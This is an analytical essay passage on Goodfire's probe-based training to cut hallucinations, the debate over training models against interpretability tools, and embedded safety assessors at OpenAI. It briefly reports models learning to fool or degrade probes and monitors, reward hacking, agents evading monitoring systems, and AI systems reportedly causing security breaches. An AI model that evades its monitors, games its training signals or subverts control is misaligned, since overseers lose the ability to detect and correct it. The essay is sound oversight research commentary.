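### Features as Rewards

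Goodfire's first published example of intentional design was an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well for maths and code, where a computer can easily check the answer. Checking a biography takes a web search for every claim, which is too slow and expensive to do throughout training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this checking once and then trained probes to imitate it.

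They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. It wrote long answers to about 21,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked around 5 million claims in them. It found about 23% of the claims to be unsupported. The researchers then trained probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations. The method works like this:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
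2. When the estimate reaches 70%, the model gets a prompt to reconsider the claim and can keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A separate probe scores the retraction or correction. The researchers multiply this score by ratings of readability and substance from the original Gemma, and the result is the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The training ran for about 360 steps. The rewards for the first 300 steps cost roughly $3,800 to compute, while using Gemini for every reward would have cost around $344,000.

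Hallucinations fell by 58% on prompts that the researchers had kept out of training, mostly because of corrections made during the answers rather than a change in the model itself. Of every 100 false claims that the original model made, 10 disappeared because the trained model was more accurate before any correction, and 13 because it fixed or retracted them. A further 35 disappeared because corrections that appeared in the answer as the model was writing it prevented later errors. The system also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the same probes and corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model's hallucinations fell by about 31%, so roughly half of the 58% reduction did not need the controversial part of the method.

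The trained model made about 63 claims per answer, the same as before, so it did not improve by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. One weakness of the measurement is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so any systematic error in its fact-checking could affect both the labels and the grades. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

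Whether the usual objection applies depends on whose activations the probes read. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained, and never read that model itself. Only the text reached the frozen copy, so a shift in the trained model's activations alone could not change the score. This removes the incentive for the shift that Wong and colleagues later found. The model could still learn to write text that fools the frozen copy, but Gemini's grading suggests that it mostly learned to make better corrections.

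The researchers also tested whether the probes still worked after training. They ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose among 32 attempted corrections. The choices were about as good as when the probes ran on the frozen copy, though this was a single run. The probes for detecting false claims did less well, catching 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, describes the transfer of the reward probes as encouraging but "only a first data point".

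This is a good answer to the claim that any use of a probe in training ruins the probe. It applies much less to training on a model's live activations, because nothing in Goodfire's setup rewarded the model for changing them. Prasad and colleagues also accept that more training might eventually make evading the probe easier than learning the behaviour.

The frozen copy may also be less useful for the problems Amodei worries about most. It can help judge whether a claim is true because it encodes roughly the same facts as the trained model. But whether the trained model is lying depends on what that model itself represents as true, and the frozen copy is a different model. Training against deception might therefore require reading the live activations, an approach for which the evidence is much worse.

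### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's larger proposal is to split each training update into parts that people can understand and keep only some of them. His example is a text with simple maths problems solved in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

To predict what a model would learn from a text, Goodfire uses the features from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it measures how far the training update pushes the activations along that feature's pattern, then multiplies the result by how strongly the feature is active. Suppose the update pushes two activations by (0.3, 0.8). A maths feature with the pattern (1, 0) and strength 2 would score 0.6, and a pirate feature with the pattern (0, 1) and strength 1 would score 0.8, so the model would learn slightly more piracy than maths. In the real example,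 other features also rose, including those for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

McGrath says the obvious next step, deleting the pirate part of the update, fails because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model learns it through another part of the network, such as a later layer. He calls this fighting backprop, after backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight.

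He prefers methods that change what the model has reason to learn, and in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution he gave inoculation prompting as an example. If a training exercise has a loophole, the developer tells the model that using it is fine. The model may still use the loophole, but doing so no longer violates its instructions, so it is less likely to pick up a general habit of cheating. Preventative steering is similar. Developers turn up an unwanted trait during training, so that the model's weights don't have to change to produce it, and then switch the steering off. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the method, so Anthropic's own researchers were also studying how to use a model's internals in training.

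McGrath eventually wants a language model to examine the parts of every update and choose among them according to written principles. This would differ from penalising a model whenever a detector fires, because the model would gain nothing by evading the detector. But the choice would only be as good as the labels. If a model learned something bad through a part of the network that the autoencoder described poorly, the supervising model would allow it. The essay reports no measurements of how well the full scheme works, and it describes the behaviours that current methods can shape as "relatively simple".

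### The argument on LessWrong

Some LessWrong users saw intentional design as an example of the "most forbidden technique", which is training a model on the same signal that people use to check it. One critic expected Goodfire to make interpretability harder overall. Another defended the slow cycle of training and evaluation that McGrath wants to replace. Because developers don't currently use a model's internals to guide training, this critic argued, they have some assurance that training hasn't made the internals look better than they are.

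Defenders replied that many safety researchers already do this. They argued that developers always train on imperfect measures of what they want, and that only experiments can show which measures fail when models are trained on them. They also questioned whether interpretability was reliable enough yet to be worth keeping out of training for use as a test. Their support had limits, and one defender was wary of repeatedly retraining a probe during a training run, because this might make the model hard for any probe to read.

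The critics' best argument was that if training on a model's activations breaks the tool used to read them, developers have nothing deeper to check. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its activations. Defenders answered that activations can support many different tools, and that one may still work when another fails.

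In his essay, McGrath similarly suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and keeping a different set for testing. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. The testing tools can be slow and thorough, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a finished model. He admits that the separation could be incomplete, because many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store concepts.

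There is now some evidence that this is a real problem. In one of the experiments by Wong and colleagues, a language model read the answers and penalised cheating. Its accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The result shows that a developer can't assume a test is independent just because it uses a different model. It doesn't show that interpretability tools would fail together, because these judges read text, and stronger ones might have lost less accuracy. McGrath called his proposal hypothetical, and until someone tests it properly, the critics' main technical objection stands.

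The two sides disagreed less about whether anyone should do the research. One of Goodfire's sharpest critics agreed that measuring these effects was valuable, though he doubted that a company with Goodfire's commercial interests was the right one to do it. The narrower objection that remained was that Goodfire would sell these methods to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. If a method seemed to stop cheating, the labs might adopt it without waiting for proof that it wasn't just hiding the cheating.

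McGrath replied that he would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only if researchers found a strong solution to the train/test problem. He also thought the leading labs were unlikely to become customers. The methods would probably require major changes to a lab's training systems, and Goodfire could hardly sell them without revealing how they worked, after which the lab wouldn't need Goodfire. A critic asked why the company didn't then promise to turn those labs away. McGrath did not make that promise in the exchange. He said a technique he was confident in would be worthless unless someone used it when it mattered, and that he had not worked out how this would happen.

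McGrath's commercial argument was weaker than his safety condition. Critics pointed out that a lab could add a probe's score to the reward late in training, and one thought the engineering would take a few days at most. They also expected a frontier lab to buy Goodfire eventually, which would remove the difficulty of sharing secrets. OpenAI has since explored an acquisition, and Goodfire has monitored some of its training runs. This doesn't break McGrath's condition, because monitoring a run is different from training on the results. But the condition was one executive's statement on a forum and would not bind a new owner or a lab that copied the published method.

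## Whether AI labs should fund and hire outside safety companies

When an AI lab invests in an outside safety company, the company gets money and benefits from the lab's reputation. The lab may also become a customer or try to buy the company. A company that depends on a lab in any of these ways has reasons not to offend it. Anthropic invested a small amount in Goodfire and let it use Anthropic's name. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, tried to buy Goodfire in 2026 and then brought Goodfire in to work on OpenAI's training runs.

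### What a $1 million cheque added

The case for lab funding is that interpretability has too few researchers, as Amodei complained, and labs can afford to pay for more. A lab's own researchers can also judge the work better than most investors can.

Goodfire is a poor example of this, because venture firms supplied nearly all of the Series A. If investors wanted more shares than the round offered, Anthropic's $1 million replaced another investor's money and paid for no extra research. Otherwise, it made the round about 2% bigger, which might cover two or three researchers for a year. The deal better illustrates the new money that Ho had expected for-profit companies to bring into safety work.

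Anthropic's name may have been worth more to Goodfire than its money. Few venture investors can tell good interpretability research from bad, so they could reasonably follow a lab that can. But this effect is hard to see in the Series B, because B Capital, which led the round, had already invested alongside Anthropic in the Series A and had ten months to watch the company for itself. Recruits and customers may have cared more about the name than investors did.

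Borrowing Anthropic's reputation can also mislead people, since "Anthropic-backed" suggests a much larger stake than half a percent. Still, disclosing an investor is much better than hiding one, and Goodfire named Anthropic as an investor from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test models. Epoch's contract stopped it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest, and the secrecy did at least as much damage as the funding itself.

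### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. While OpenAI's staff tried to work out why, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about "a possible acquisition or partnership", The Information reported that November in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. According to the article, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

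OpenAI reportedly offered to buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, summarises the report as saying that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. An independent Goodfire can sell to several labs, which would be difficult if OpenAI owned it.

A decent argument for selling to OpenAI is that Goodfire, which had spent two years working mostly on open models, could have studied some of the world's most capable models from the first day of training. But other labs would probably have lost a supplier, and the public would have lost an outside group that could publish without OpenAI's permission.

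Some of Goodfire's critics on LessWrong predicted in February that a frontier lab would buy it. Less than a year later, a lab tried, and Goodfire turned down $5 billion. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's founders care about independence, but founders who expect every leading lab to become a customer might also refuse because they think $5 billion is too low. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, tells his readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives.

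Anthropic's stake was almost certainly too small to block a sale of Goodfire. If Anthropic invested to keep a rival from acquiring a good interpretability team, the stake gave it very little power to do so.

### What the four assessors agreed to

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm while a company is using it internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and nobody can test those from outside. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

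The proposed solution was embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside an AI company with access to internal models and records. Anthropic promised to set up such a programme, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these principles, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers often give companies this time, though it also lets a company prepare its response.

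Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs had a legitimate worry about trade secrets, though another of Reuters' sources pointed out that these can overlap with the information people need to judge a model's risk.

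On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. Their jobs differ a lot:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control and whether they have tried to do so in internal use.
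- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire is using its platform to monitor and debug training runs.

They also report to different people. Apollo plans two public reports. Transluce will publish one report and give the full version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

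Mowshowitz wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He was still glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, and both reactions make sense. If Goodfire finds a problem during a training run and OpenAI fixes it, that may well do more for safety than a report six months later. But calling Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce all "embedded assessors" makes Goodfire's role sound more like an outside check than it is, because Goodfire is mainly there to help with OpenAI's safety work, while the other two are there to judge it.

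The OpenAI job also brings Goodfire close to the repeated scanning during production runs that Amodei warned against. Whether it amounts to that will depend on how often Goodfire reports its findings and what OpenAI's researchers change in response. McGrath had promised on LessWrong that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. A critic thanked him and asked how the company could then serve the leading labs, which had said this was their aim, and that question now applies to its work for OpenAI.

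### Pay, publication and access

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace, and pays nothing to Transluce or its staff. It's less clear what OpenAI pays the other three. This matters most for Goodfire, because it has investors who expect a return and OpenAI could become one of its largest customers.

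Transluce took no money, but OpenAI still controls the terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and reviews the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI turned down and how that affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because outsiders can already test released models, and much of the case for embedding evaluators was that dangerous behaviour may appear before release. For internal models, the public will have to rely on the board committee.

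Apollo negotiated somewhat different terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something important it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The terms therefore protect Apollo's right to say that something is missing better than its right to publish the finding itself.

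Several safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo, at least, can talk only to employees on a pre-approved list. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who can see only what OpenAI chooses to show will struggle to find a problem OpenAI hasn't thought of.

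OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

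Both accounts can be true, because access can be deep but cover only a few systems. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had accepted terms that it said did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, so the complaint shouldn't have surprised OpenAI. It suggests that Apollo's right to criticise the arrangement has some value in practice.

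### Reasons not to offend

People usually worry that an evaluator funded by a lab will soften its findings to keep getting paid. Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, as the Transluce agreement shows. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI can decide not to have it back. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this standard can't deal with the promise of future access being used to influence an evaluator now.

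Some evidence suggests that evaluators resist this pressure. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI made METR an embedded assessor the next month and provisionally agreed to another test of its monitors. But METR is unusually well known, and a lab that dropped it after a critical report would look bad. A smaller group might not have that protection, and outsiders rarely learn what criticism an evaluator left out.

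Jobs can have the same effect as contracts. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to say whether any of its staff on the project also work for the company it is evaluating or for a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman complains that this question doesn't cover people who recently left such a company or have an offer from one. He notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years. In one of his examples, someone who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks and raised concerns in its report about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, so the talks did not obviously soften the assessment.

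Acquisition talks raise this problem for a whole company. If OpenAI returned with a higher offer, everyone at Goodfire who owns shares could make money, including people now working on OpenAI's training runs. A question about current employment wouldn't reveal that. AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, and a careful evaluator would take it to cover recent sale talks. But Goodfire's wish to stay on good terms with a possible buyer is a stronger incentive than any created by Anthropic's $1 million.

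Former employees can be a safeguard because they may speak up if a company has gone easy on a client. In the February argument on LessWrong, one critic alleged that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of the agreements were secret. McGrath called the resulting distrust fair. He declined to discuss the details but said that Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement terms in its default paperwork.

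His reply implies that the default paperwork used to include them. It leaves open whether the secret agreements existed and whether the old paperwork still binds the people who signed it. Safety researchers are especially sensitive about this because of OpenAI's history. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes how OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The critic did not accuse Goodfire of making such threats. Goodfire could settle much of the matter by publicly releasing everyone who signed.

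### A rival's shares

If Anthropic kept its shares, it part-owns a company that works inside its main competitor. The shares alone don't make it very likely that Goodfire's researchers would pass on OpenAI's secrets or favour Anthropic when they report on OpenAI. An investor with so small a share normally has little say in the company and no right to see a client's research. Anthropic would also profit slightly if OpenAI were pleased with Goodfire's work, so the stake gives Anthropic no financial reason to want the project to fail.

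Menlo Ventures is a closer link between Anthropic and Goodfire, because it owns shares in Anthropic and Menlo's Deedy Das sits on Goodfire's board. Nothing suggests that Das or Menlo has misused this position. But if OpenAI is worried about Anthropic's influence over Goodfire, it should worry more about a director whose firm has a large investment in Anthropic than about Anthropic's own small stake. If Goodfire assessed a company, AEF-1 would require it to disclose shares held by that company's competitor, but it isn't obvious that this rule covers a venture firm that owns part of the competitor.

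The safeguards that OpenAI and other labs have described mostly address people and information, and do little about ownership. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts, and "cool off periods". Reuters reported that labs had also discussed having their own employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such measures make leaks less likely, but the presence of lab staff could make other employees less willing to speak freely.

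Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 rules out evaluators financially controlled by the company they evaluate, but not those controlled by its competitors. He uses Anthropic's stake in Goodfire as his example, but notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A stake of this size almost certainly gives it none, so Goodfire is a weak example of a real gap. The gap would matter more if labs bought larger stakes or invested in several evaluators. It is unclear whether Anthropic has invested in other safety or interpretability startups since 2025.

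A rule from medicine would fit Goodfire fairly well. On the panels that write treatment guidelines for two American heart associations, a member with ties to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, Goodfire could help OpenAI find and fix problems, while groups without its commercial ties decided whether a model was safe enough to use. The current arrangement is close to this, because Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The conflict of interest would become much more serious if OpenAI started citing Goodfire's work as independent evidence that its models were safe.
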